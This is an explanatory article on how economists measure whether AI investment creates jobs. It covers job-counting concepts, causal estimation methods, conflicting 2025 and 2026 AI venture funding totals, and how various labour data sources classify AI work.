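# Does AI Investment Create Jobs? How the Effect Is Measured and What Has Been Found

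## What does it mean to say that investment creates jobs?

Investment is spending on things that will stay useful, such as a factory, a machine, a piece of software or a young company that is not yet profitable. Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. Venture capital is money that investors exchange for shares in young private companies, such as startups that build AI models or sell AI products. Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets. For the big technology firms, that increasingly means data centres, which are buildings full of computers that run AI systems, along with their chips and power equipment.

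Companies and politicians often attach a number of jobs to AI investment, but that number can mean different things. It may count people already on a payroll or positions that a company hopes to fill five years from now. It may combine builders who will leave after eighteen months with technicians who will stay for decades. It usually leaves out changes in employment elsewhere. Economists have fairly settled terms for these distinctions.

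### Counting the jobs

Employment is a stock, the number of people in work on a given date. Hires and separations (people who quit, retire or lose their jobs) are flows, which raise or lower that number over a period. A company that starts the year with 500 employees, hires 120 people and loses 100 ends the year with 520. It can truthfully report 120 hires, although it has added only 20 jobs.

Official US statistics count the movement of workers and changes in the number of jobs separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*, distinguishes worker flows, which are the hires and separations of individual people, from job flows, which are changes in the size of each workplace. To measure job flows, the Bureau adds up the jobs gained at workplaces that opened or expanded during a quarter (gross job gains) and subtracts the jobs lost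 at workplaces that closed or shrank (gross job losses) to get the net change. An office that lets 30 clerks go and hires 30 engineers in the same quarter therefore adds 60 to worker flows and nothing to job flows. The distinction matters for AI because it may change the kind of people an employer wants without changing how many.

The jobs created by a single investment can be counted as gross or net. Gross jobs are those that appear at the firm or site that received the money. Net jobs are the change in total employment after subtracting jobs lost, moved or prevented elsewhere. They have to be counted within a defined area, and the choice of area can change the result. If a new employer hires 200 workers from the next county and their old jobs disappear, the employer's county gains 200 jobs, but the state containing both counties gains none.

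Investment also affects workers whom the investor never employs. *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2009), which estimated the effects of the US government's stimulus spending after the financial crisis, sets out the usual division of jobs into three types. Direct jobs are at the project itself, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs exist because both sets of workers spend their pay. For a data centre, these would be the technicians in the building, the people who make its cooling units, and some of the staff in the shops where these workers spend their wages. Including induced jobs can change the total considerably. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis therefore publishes two sets of multipliers, only one of which includes induced effects (Bess and Ambargis, *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, 2011).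 Multipliers are the ratios that convert an initial piece of spending into a total effect.

A job-year, meaning one person employed for one year, accounts for how long a job lasts. Suppose a data centre employs 1,500 builders for two years and then 100 technicians for twenty. Construction provides 3,000 job-years and operation provides 2,000, but a headline of "1,600 jobs" adds the two groups together without regard to how long they work. The choice of unit can also change the size of a figure. From the same calculation, the Council of Economic Advisers put the effect of the stimulus at 3.5 million jobs in the last quarter of 2010 and at 6.8 million job-years by the end of 2012. Job counts also differ in how they treat hours. The Bureau of Economic Analysis model counts a person who works four hours a week the same as one who works forty, while the Council asked recipients of stimulus money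 to convert hours into full-time equivalents.

### Two routes from AI money to employment

Investment spending pays for staff, builders and suppliers, which adds jobs where the money is spent for as long as the spending continues. It can also remove jobs elsewhere, because builders and electricity are in limited supply, and a data centre may take electricians who might otherwise be wiring a hospital. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, pointed to signs that AI investment was pushing up the price of chips, construction labour and electricity.

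The technology that the investment pays for can then raise or lower other firms' demand for workers. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a range of tasks that firms give either to people or to machines and software. When firms automate, machines take over tasks that people used to do, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with database design and computer security. This is the reinstatement effect.

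Their model puts tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, workers' share of income is *N* − *I*, so automation, which raises *I*, lowers it, and new tasks, which raise *N*, increase it. The wage bill, the total employers pay for labour, is value added (the value of output minus bought-in inputs) multiplied by that share.

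An invented example shows how AI can either raise or lower an industry's wage bill. The industry has value added of $100 million and a labour share of 60 per cent, so it pays $60 million in wages. AI takes over a tenth of the tasks that people did, and the labour share falls to 54 per cent. If cheaper production lifts value added to $105 million, the wage bill drops to $56.7 million. If it lifts value added to $115 million, the wage bill rises to $62.1 million. Value added has to grow by about 11 per cent to keep the wage bill at $60 million. Labour therefore does worst when a technology replaces people but is only slightly better or cheaper than they were. In this model, Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out how a change in the wage bill divides between the number of jobs and the level of pay, which depends on how many people are willing to work at each wage.

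The two routes also differ in timing. Cook (2026), in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, described firms as already investing heavily in data centres and chips in anticipation of future productivity gains. A country can therefore be partway through building data centres before most of the effect on other firms' hiring appears.

### A worked example

Suppose a startup raises $100 million to build software that answers customer enquiries. All the numbers here are invented.

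| What happens | Change in jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The startup hires 50 people | +50 | 50 |
| Its suppliers add staff | +15 | 65 |
| Its customers use the software and cut posts | −20 | 45 |
| Other employers never refill some of the posts that the startup's recruits left | −10 | 35 |

Gross jobs are 50 and net jobs are 35. The example assumes no induced jobs, to keep the sum short. Of the figures in the table, the startup's own payroll would show only the 50.

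People most often forget the last row. Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2004), in *What Are Jobs Worth?*, point out that most people who take new jobs already have one, so it matters what happens to the jobs they leave. For example, an engineer leaves a bank for the startup, the bank hires a replacement from an insurer, and the insurer then has a vacancy. Persky and colleagues call this a job chain. It ends when someone who was unemployed, outside the labour force or living in another region fills the vacancy, or when an employer decides not to fill it. If the bank never replaces the engineer, the startup's new job has moved a worker without adding to total employment.

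The figure of 35 still assumes that the $100 million would otherwise have sat idle, which is seldom what investors do with money. Without this startup, they might have backed a medical-device maker or bought shares in a firm that was building warehouses. The counterfactual is what employment would have been without the investment. If the same money would otherwise have financed 40 jobs, also counted net, the effect of the funding is 35 − 40, or minus 5. The startup still employs 50 people, but five fewer people are in work overall than without the investment. If the alternative would have financed only 10 jobs, the effect is plus 25.

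An estimate for a whole economy also has to assume how the central bank would respond. The Council of Economic Advisers assumed in its stimulus estimates that the Federal Reserve would keep its interest rate constant, because the Council expected the rate to stay near zero for some time. Usually the Federal Reserve raises the rate when spending surges, and higher borrowing costs then stop some projects elsewhere. The same billion dollars tends to add more net jobs in a slump, when idle workers are easy to find, than in a year when builders are already scarce.

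### Why simple comparisons mislead

Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and the obvious way is to compare firms that received money with firms that did not. Suppose funded startups grow from 20 employees to 60 over three years, while unfunded ones grow from 20 to 30. The gap is 30 employees, but not all of it is necessarily due to the money, because venture capitalists try to choose companies that are likely to grow. If the funded startups would have reached 50 employees anyway, the money added 10 jobs at each. The other 20 are the selection effect, the part of the gap that comes from investors choosing firms that already had better prospects.

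Samila and Sorenson (2011), in *Venture Capital, Entrepreneurship, and Economic Growth*, raise the related concern that venture capital may replace finance the same firms would have found elsewhere. The same difficulty arises with places. A data centre needs a strong connection to the electricity grid, good internet links, roads and usually water, and counties that have all of these may well have been growing faster than their neighbours before any developer approached them.

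A medical trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who gets the drug, so that the two groups are alike on average. Investors don't choose where to put their money at random, so economists look for natural experiments, situations in which events happened to sort similar people, firms or places into different groups. The Nobel Prize's background essay *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known example from the early 1990s, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared how fast-food employment changed on each side of the border.

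This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. In an invented example, employment rises from 10,000 to 10,600 in a county that gets a data centre, and from 9,000 to 9,400 in a similar county without one. Afterwards the host county has 1,200 more jobs than the other, but it already had 1,000 more at the start. Its own gain of 600 includes any growth shared by the whole region. Subtracting the other county's gain of 400 gives an estimated effect of 200 jobs.

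The estimate of 200 depends on the assumption that both counties would have grown by the same amount without the data centre, which economists call parallel trends. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks sets aside estimates that fail a test of this assumption, since failure means the places that got a data centre were already growing differently. Passing the test for earlier years makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove that it holds for later ones.

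If 50 of the host county's jobs came from the comparison county, the method counts them twice, as a gain in the host county and a loss in the comparison county. The subtraction also removes anything that affects both counties equally, such as a rise in interest rates or a nationwide loss of clerical work to AI. Difference-in-differences can show that one place did better than another, but estimating a national total from that result takes more assumptions.

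Another way to deal with selection is to use an instrument, which is something that shifts investment but affects employment only through that investment. Samila and Sorenson used the returns on universities' invested funds, called endowments. Endowments are among the main backers of venture capital funds, and after a good year they have more money to invest, for reasons that have little to do with how promising the startups in a given city are. In simplified terms, the researcher first works out how much venture funding rises when endowment returns are high, and then how much employment rises along with it. If good returns bring funding to 10 extra startups in a city, and that city ends up with 200 extra jobs, the estimate is 20 jobs per startup funded.

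The estimate is valid only if endowments' wealth affects jobs through venture capital and in no other way. If a booming stock market enriches endowments and also encourages every employer in the city to hire, the estimate includes jobs that venture capital did not create. Researchers have to argue that no such link exists, or adjust for the ones they know about, because the data cannot settle the question completely. The estimate also applies only to those whose situation the instrument changed, as the Nobel Prize essay explains. Here, those are the startups that got money because endowments were flush, and the effect could be quite different for a company that investors would have backed in any year.

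### Supported, created and announced jobs

A claim that investment "supports" jobs needs different evidence from a claim that it "creates" them. A "supported" job is usually an accounting result. *Jobs Supported by Exports Methodology* (Rasmussen, 2026) explains how the US International Trade Administration calculates its figures. The agency divides each industry's employment by its output to get the number of workers per dollar of output. It then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how much output from each industry goes into a given export, and multiplies that output by the industry's workers per dollar. The total is the amount of labour used to produce the exports. The calculation doesn't estimate what those workers would be doing if the exports stopped, so the Congressional Research Service, in *International Trade and Jobs*, describes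 the jobs as "supported—not created".

The number of supported jobs can therefore fall even when spending rises, which would be puzzling if it measured cause and effect. *Jobs Supported by Exports 2023* (KurtzFreilich and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that the value of US exports rose by 1.1 per cent in 2023 while the number of jobs they supported fell by about 80,000. Productivity had risen, export prices had fallen and the mix of goods had changed, so a billion dollars of exports corresponded to 3,894 jobs instead of 3,926. The drop does not mean that exporters laid off 80,000 people. Claims that AI spending "supports" some number of jobs generally rest on the same kind of multiplication.

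To say that an investment "created" jobs is to claim that those jobs would not exist without it. In practice, the word often means less. Under the Council of Economic Advisers' reporting rules for the stimulus, a created job was a new position that had been filled, and a retained job was an existing position that would have ended without the money. Only the second definition considers what would have happened otherwise, so an employer could report a job as created even if it would have added the job anyway. For its own economy-wide estimates, the Council used a stricter test, comparing employment with a baseline without the stimulus.

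An "announced" job does not exist yet, and whoever announces it generally has a reason to make the project look attractive. The company may later delay the work, shrink it or automate part of it. Announcements also tend to leave out whether the jobs are temporary or permanent, or direct or induced. The distinction between announced and actual jobs matters a great deal for AI at present because so much of the investment has only been announced. Cook, in the speech that Axios reported, put companies' announced data-centre plans at roughly $1.5 trillion and took the figure as a sign that much of the spending was still to come. Many of the jobs promised with that spending must therefore not exist yet either.

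## How much money is going into AI, and what does it buy?

Published totals for AI investment in the same year differ by tens of billions of dollars. Private companies rarely have to publish full details of what they raise, so data firms piece the totals together from press releases, regulatory filings and similar sources. Each firm also uses its own definitions of venture capital and AI companies. Anyone estimating jobs from an investment total has to know what the total includes.

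### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

*Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts worldwide venture capital for AI firms in 2025 at $258.7 billion, or 61 per cent of all venture capital. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, puts it at about $211 billion. The bank MUFG cites a figure of $244 billion from the data firm PitchBook. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives $285.9 billion for the United States alone, more than the OECD's worldwide total. The quarterly *Venture Monitor*, from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), gives $209.0 billion for US companies (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026).

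| Compiler | Companies covered | AI total, 2025 | AI share of all venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | World | $258.7 billion | 61% |
| PitchBook, via MUFG | World | $244 billion | 53% |
| Crunchbase | World | about $211 billion | about 48% |
| Stanford AI Index | United States | $285.9 billion | not comparable |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States | $209.0 billion | 65% |
| OECD | United States | $194 billion | not given |

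The Stanford figure is so high partly because it covers private investment in general, which is broader than venture capital. The three worldwide totals differ because their compilers disagree about how much of the venture market is AI. They roughly agree on the size of the whole market: $427.1 billion for the OECD, $440 billion for Crunchbase (as reported by Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*) and about $460 billion for PitchBook, if its $244 billion is 53 per cent of the market. The OECD has the smallest market and the largest AI share. It identifies AI firms from the industry categories of its data supplier, Preqin, and from an automated keyword search of company descriptions. A payroll-software firm that starts describing its product as "AI-powered" could therefore be added to the total without changing what it does or whom it hires.

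The trend in AI investment also depends on whose data a researcher uses, which matters when comparing investment with employment. In the OECD's data, AI firms raised almost exactly as much in 2025 as in 2021, when the total was $257.3 billion. PitchBook-NVCA's series for US companies rises 72 per cent over the same period, from $121.2 billion to $209.0 billion.

These totals leave out what established companies and governments spend on AI from their own budgets. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related spending on lasting assets (capital formation) in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year.

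### Funding in 2026

US companies raised $515.8 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA (2026), 44 per cent more than in the whole of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7 per cent of it, or about $427 billion. Funding slowed during the year, to $98.4 billion in the third quarter.

Crunchbase's worldwide figures show the same pattern. Riley reports that startups raised $305 billion in the first quarter and $205 billion in the second. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives a figure of $159 billion for the third. AI's share fell from about 80 per cent to just over 70 per cent and then to 64 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, raised $217 billion between them in the first half of the year, and the third quarter had no round on that scale, so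 the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors were losing interest in AI.

Other counts of third-quarter venture funding are higher. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports a total of $170.9 billion from the accountancy firm KPMG, and Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports $187.2 billion from the research firm CB Insights. CB Insights and Crunchbase almost agree on how much went to AI, at $103.3 billion and $102 billion, but they differ on the rest, so AI's share is 55 per cent by CB Insights' count and 64 per cent by Crunchbase's. CB Insights seems to define "startup" broadly, since its list of the quarter's largest European fundraisings includes Liverpool Football Club, with $2.2 billion.

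### A few companies take most of the money

Four companies raised $188 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent of the world's venture funding on Crunchbase's first count, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Crunchbase has since raised its total for the quarter, so the share is now about 62 per cent. In the United States, five companies raised $195.6 billion of the quarter's $267.2 billion in venture funding (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026).

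Funding was already concentrated in 2025. The OECD found that rounds of more than $100 million made up about 73 per cent of the value of AI venture deals that year, and the five largest came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total. The average AI deal was worth $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million. Across all US venture capital, not only AI, PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) put the ten largest deals at 38.9 per cent of the money invested in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, rounds below $100 million attracted $51.4 billion, or 12.5 per cent of US venture funding, down from 43.8 per cent in 2024.

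Because of this concentration, the number of jobs the money pays for depends mainly on the budgets of a few very large companies, and a typical startup's spending is a poor guide to those budgets. A $5 million round might go mostly to the salaries of a small team, whereas a company that raises tens of billions to train AI models needs an enormous amount of computing.

### The investor's country and the company's country

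A national total for AI venture capital can count either the money a country's investors supply or the money its companies receive. According to the OECD, US investors supplied $124 billion in 2025, while US companies received $194 billion. UK investors supplied $20.7 billion, and UK companies received $13.8 billion. Jobs depend more on where a company is than on where its investors are, because companies usually hire where they are based. However, PitchBook-NVCA counts any company with its headquarters in the United States as American, and such a company may employ engineers in London or Bangalore.

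*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about hiring indices, shows how much the choice can change a result. It uses the OECD's data on AI venture capital by industry for European countries, which assign each investment to the investor's country. IT infrastructure appears to take 65.2 per cent of "European" AI venture capital in 2025, but 27.8 per cent when only the EU's member states are counted.

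| Rows included | Total, 2024 | Total, 2025 | IT infrastructure's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European countries | $23.7 billion | $62.0 billion | 65.2% |
| Without the United Kingdom | $13.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 37.1% |
| EU member states | $10.6 billion | $13.8 billion | 27.8% |

UK investors' funding of IT infrastructure, roughly $33 billion, makes up about 54 per cent of the total for all the European countries. The companies they funded could be anywhere. If a London fund backs a company building data centres in Texas, the construction jobs are in Texas, but the investment appears in the European total. Whether Europe had a boom also depends on which countries are counted. Across all the countries, funding grew 2.6-fold in a year, while among EU members it rose by 30 per cent and stayed below its 2021 level.

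Bertamini and colleagues also found that the data provider's own EU total is about 2.8 times the sum of its member states, and could not reconcile the two. The UK rows in their data add up to about $43 billion, more than twice the figure for British investors in the OECD's published brief. Anyone using these series to explain European employment should probably treat the levels as uncertain, both for individual countries and for the EU as a whole.

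### Why a dollar raised is not a dollar of wages

Funding announcements can overstate the money a company has available to pay people. Many of the largest rounds include money that investors had already promised, or arrive in tranches, which are instalments that may depend on the company meeting targets. PitchBook-NVCA note that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, so the headline overstated the new money. Riley's account of Crunchbase's data suggests that the second-quarter total of $205 billion includes the full $65 billion, and would be $190 billion without the earlier commitments. Tranches also delay when a company can spend the money. If it announces $10 billion and receives $2 billion a year for five years, its first-year payroll can draw on at most a fifth of the announced sum.

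In a secondary sale, employees and early investors sell shares they already own, so the buyer's money goes to them and not to the company. The NVCA, announcing its 2026 yearbook, said that secondary sales returned nearly as much capital to investors in 2025 as exits, the stock-market listings and takeovers through which investors normally get their money back. In early 2026 secondary sales were on course to equal the previous year's record, according to CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026). When one announcement combines new shares with a sale of existing ones, only the money from the new shares can pay for the company's hiring. The sellers may spend their proceeds, but any jobs this supports are an induced effect, which is much less certain.

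AI developers spend a large part of the money they actually receive on renting computers, so investment totals can count the same money twice. In an invented example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab spends $2 billion on staff and other costs and $8 billion on renting computers from the same cloud company, which uses $6 billion of that rent to buy servers. The venture capital total includes the $10 billion, and the cloud company's capital expenditure includes the $6 billion. Adding the two gives $16 billion of "AI investment", although only $10 billion went in. The servers and the jobs installing them are real, but the $6 billion was already counted in the $10 billion.

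Arrangements of this kind are common, but the amount of money involved is hard to determine. Cloud companies tie their investments in AI developers to long-term cloud contracts, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia put more than $40 billion into shares of AI companies in the first four months of 2026. Huxiu also attributes 87.9 per cent of the value of US venture deals in AI to corporate investors. That share probably includes the full value of every round a corporation joined, and so overstates how much of the money came from corporations.

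The overlap is more direct when a startup builds data centres itself. Crusoe, a data-centre company, raised $3.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Whatever it spends on buildings and chips counts once as venture capital and again as capital expenditure. The OECD's largest category of AI venture capital is IT infrastructure and hosting, with $109.3 billion in 2025, or 42 per cent of the total. However, not all of that can be counted as spending on data centres. The OECD reports only $35.3 billion for generative AI firms, whose systems produce text, images and the like, while MUFG lists a $40 billion financing for OpenAI alone that year. At least some of the money that went to AI labs must therefore be under another heading.

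### Imported chips and GDP

Many of the chips and servers that the money buys come from abroad, and the jobs of making them are abroad too. This affects how AI spending enters gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP because the other items include things made in other countries. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a data centre, $600 million of it on imported servers and $400 million on local building work and equipment. Investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $600 million, and GDP rises by $400 million. The imported servers do not reduce GDP, because the subtraction only cancels the $600 million already included in investment. Comparing the full $1 billion with a country's growth makes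 the project's contribution look two and a half times as large as it is.

Raising money does not in itself add to GDP. When a startup sells new shares, investors swap cash for part ownership, and nobody has produced anything yet. Production and most employment begin when the startup spends the cash. GDP also avoids the double counting described above, because statisticians count only the value each business adds to what it buys from others.

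Even the domestic part of AI spending may involve few workers. Suppose a US company designs a chip, pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make it and sells it to a US data centre for $30,000. Investment rises by $30,000 and imports by $10,000, so the sale adds $20,000 to GDP. Because the chip is already designed, selling one more takes hardly any labour, and most of the $20,000 is profit. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this means that value added rises while labour's share of it falls.

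An economy's employment grows at roughly the rate of GDP growth minus the growth in output per worker. In a country with a GDP of $1 trillion and 8 million workers, the average worker produces $125,000 a year. If an AI boom adds an industry with 10,000 workers who produce $1 million each, or $10 billion in total, GDP grows by 1 per cent but employment grows by only 0.125 per cent. If other firms then use AI to produce the same output with slightly fewer people, total employment can fall while GDP keeps rising. GDP growth driven by AI investment is therefore weak evidence that the investment has created jobs.

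### From dollars to job-years

A simple formula converts an amount of money into the employment that it pays for directly:

job-years = amount × staff share of spending ÷ yearly cost per worker

If an AI lab spends 15 per cent of its money on staff, and each worker costs $400,000 a year including benefits and payroll taxes, then $1 billion of spending pays for 375 job-years ($150 million divided by $400,000).

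Both values are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them, so it makes more sense to look at a range until audited costs are available. OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially for stock-market listings by mid-2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, and a public prospectus from either would include those costs.

| Staff share of spending | At $200,000 per worker | At $400,000 per worker | At $1 million per worker |
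|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| 15% | 750 | 375 | 150 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 750 | 300 |
| 60% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 |

*Job-years that $1 billion pays for directly.*

Pay in shares complicates the last step. A lab that gives its researchers half of their pay in its own stock spends half as much cash on each of them, so the same billion dollars lasts longer. The formula should use either cash costs throughout or total costs throughout, but press reports of pay at AI companies do not always make clear whether their figures include stock.

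The concentration of funding also has a large effect on how many jobs it pays for. Suppose that small startups spend 60 per cent of their money on staff who cost $200,000 each. A billion dollars spread over 200 rounds of $5 million, the size of the OECD's median deal, would then pay for 3,000 job-years, eight times as many as the same sum in the hands of the lab. Applied to all US venture funding in the first half of 2026, these assumptions give about 154,000 job-years for the $51.4 billion in rounds below $100 million and about 135,000 for the $361.3 billion in larger ones, so an eighth of the money would pay for more than half of the direct employment. The total is about 290,000 job-years, or fewer than 100,000 people if the companies spend the money over three years, in a country with some 160 million employees. The estimate is crude, since some of the companies behind large rounds make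 drugs or vehicles and probably spend more on people than an AI lab does, but it suggests that a record funding total can go with quite modest hiring.

The 85 per cent that the lab does not spend on its own staff also pays for work elsewhere. Estimating that work means applying the formula again to each supplier, using the supplier's own staff share and wages and leaving out spending on imports. If $700 million of the lab's $1 billion goes to a cloud company that spends 5 per cent of it on staff at $200,000 each, that adds 175 job-years. If another $105 million of the $700 million pays for new buildings, and 40 per cent of that is wages for builders who cost $100,000 a year, construction adds 420 more. In this invented example, the suppliers provide more employment than the lab does.

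A developer would also include the builders' 420 job-years in the jobs it announced for the data centre. An analyst who adds jobs from AI funding to jobs from data-centre spending therefore counts those builders twice, for the same reason that the dollar totals overlap. All of these job figures are gross.

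## What do hiring data count as an AI job, and can they show net job growth?

Funding totals give only a rough idea of how many people the money employs, so researchers also use employers' payrolls, surveys that ask people about their work, job advertisements and online professional profiles. Each source has its own rule for deciding which jobs involve software or AI, so the same person can be classified differently. A machine-learning engineer at a bank is counted as a bank employee in payroll data, a software developer or data scientist in an occupational survey, and an AI specialist on LinkedIn.

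### Payroll data and industry codes

Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It assigns every workplace to an industry according to its main activity. AI has no industry code. The closest codes are computer systems design, which covers firms that write or manage software for clients, and publishing, which includes software publishers along with newspaper and book publishers. An AI lab could also fall under scientific research, along with firms that develop drugs.

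| US industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design and related services | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −25,600 |
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −23,500 |
| Scientific research and development | 906,900 | 925,100 | +18,200 |
| All industries except farming | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +885,000 |

These seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) show the two software-related industries shrinking by 1.1 and 2.6 per cent in a year of record AI funding. They can't show whether those industries would have shrunk more or less without the money. For software publishers alone, the Bureau's annual index rose by 14.6 per cent in 2022 and 2.3 per cent in 2023, then fell by 1.2 per cent in 2024. The index is available in *Employment for Information* on FRED, the data service of the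 Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

An industry code covers everyone at a workplace, whatever their job. *Latest Employment Data Reflects Drag on Tech Hiring as Employers Navigate Uncertainty* (Georgia CEO, 2026) reports that US technology companies employ about 5.3 million people, an estimate CompTIA, which trains and certifies IT workers, made from the Bureau's data. CompTIA counts all types of positions at these companies, so its estimate includes a software publisher's accountants but not a bank's AI engineers. If banks, hospitals and insurers hired most AI specialists, employment in the software industries could fall while the number of AI jobs rose.

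Payroll data are also slow to pick up new firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds new businesses to its sample only twice a year. In the meantime, it uses a model to estimate the net effect of openings and closures from past patterns. If AI startups are opening faster than those patterns imply, the monthly figures will be too low until the Bureau's annual correction, which uses nearly complete counts from unemployment-insurance tax records. The survey also leaves out self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue for this reason that payroll statistics record changes at existing firms promptly and new activity late.

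### Occupation codes

The Bureau's other monthly survey asks roughly 60,000 households what work each person does, so it counts software developers whether they work for Microsoft, a hospital or themselves. Because the sample is small, total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the household survey can distinguish the change from chance, compared with about 122,000 in the payroll survey. Figures for a single occupation rest on a small part of the sample, so their monthly movements can be mostly noise.

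Occupation codes also don't separate developers who build AI systems from those who maintain a payroll program. An OECD working paper, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, gets round this by combining vacancy data with employment data. It defines the AI workforce as people with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. To estimate the size of this workforce, it multiplies the share of vacancies in each occupation that list such skills by the number of people in that occupation. In simplified terms, if a country has 100,000 software developers and a tenth of the advertisements for developers list AI skills, the method counts 10,000 developers as AI workers.

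Unlike most other measures of AI hiring, this method gives a number of people. But it assumes that people already in an occupation have the skills that employers now advertise for. When demand for a skill is new, the estimate will probably be too high, because employers advertise for the skill before most of their existing staff have learned it.

### Job postings

Job postings data are detailed and available quickly. Companies that collect online advertisements count AI jobs by searching the text for terms such as "machine learning". PwC, a consultancy, counted 68,000 more specialist AI postings in the UK in 2025 than the year before, a rise of 61 per cent, according to *AI hiring and wages in UK surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). Those figures imply an increase from roughly 111,000 to 179,000. An earlier OECD study, *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, found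 that AI-related vacancies made up less than 1 per cent of all online postings, mostly in information technology and professional services.

The number of AI jobs counted depends on the list of terms and on how many of them an advertisement must contain. An advertisement for a marketing manager who can use ChatGPT may or may not match. If an employer describes itself as "a leader in AI" in every advertisement, its cleaning vacancies could be counted as AI jobs. *Demand for AI Skills in Jobs* (2021), another OECD paper, includes separate counts by number of keywords, so readers can see how much the total depends on the threshold. OECD.AI, the OECD's online observatory of AI policy, uses a more elaborate method for advertisements from the job site Adzuna. *Adzuna data* describes a method that draws on about 800 concepts, groups them by similarity of meaning and smooths the daily results with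 a three-month moving average. The smoothing reduces noise but makes sudden changes in demand look gradual.

The number of job postings can also differ from the number of people hired. Employers may advertise the same vacancy on several sites, use one advertisement to hire ten people, or fill a job through personal contacts without advertising. Some vacancies stay empty. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), conducted for the UK government, found that the supply of AI talent was not keeping pace and that employers were having more difficulty recruiting. An employer that fails to fill a job may advertise it again, so postings can rise because hiring is going badly. A count of postings also leaves out the jobs that the same employers cut.

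### Profile data

LinkedIn has more than a billion members, many of whom update their profiles when they change jobs. The main reason for using such data, according to *The AI Workforce*, an article about LinkedIn's partnership with OECD.AI, is that official classifications can be slow to add new AI occupations and skills. LinkedIn sorts members' job titles into about 15,000 occupations, and sorts those into about 3,600 broader groups. It counts a group as an "AI job" if AI skills are common enough in it for LinkedIn to treat them as necessary. Examples include machine-learning engineer and data scientist. Members who work in these jobs count as "AI talent".

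LinkedIn data leave out people without profiles, who are unlikely to be a random sample of workers. OECD.AI tries to limit the problem by including only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40 per cent of the labour force, with an exception for India, according to its method note, *LinkedIn data*. It also requires at least 10 AI hires in any given month, but in a country with only 10, five more would raise AI hiring by 50 per cent.

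Members also write their own profiles. If a firm renames its data analysts "AI specialists" and they update their titles, the number of AI workers on LinkedIn can rise without any hiring or change in anyone's work. LinkedIn has also changed its own definitions. In 2023 it split AI skills into "AI engineering", such as machine learning, and "AI literacy", such as writing instructions for ChatGPT. Its definitions of AI occupations also became more specific with that year's data, according to *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*. A data series that spans such a change can jump for reasons unrelated to hiring.

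| Worker | Payroll data | Household survey | Job postings | Profile data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer at a bank | Bank job | Software or data job | AI job, if advertised | AI job, if the engineer has a profile |
| Accountant at a software publisher | Software job | Accounting job | AI job only if the advertisement mentions AI | Not an AI job |
| Self-employed app developer | Missing | Software job | Usually missing | Depends on title and skills |
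| Analyst whose post becomes "AI specialist" | No change | Probably no change | New AI job, if advertised | Possibly a new AI job |

### A government count of the AI sector

Official classifications in the UK have the same gap as those in the United States. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) last revised in September 2026, reports that AI is not visible enough in existing economic statistics to isolate its effect fully. The ONS plans a separate set of accounts for AI. Until those are available, the closest thing to an official count is an annual study that the government commissions.

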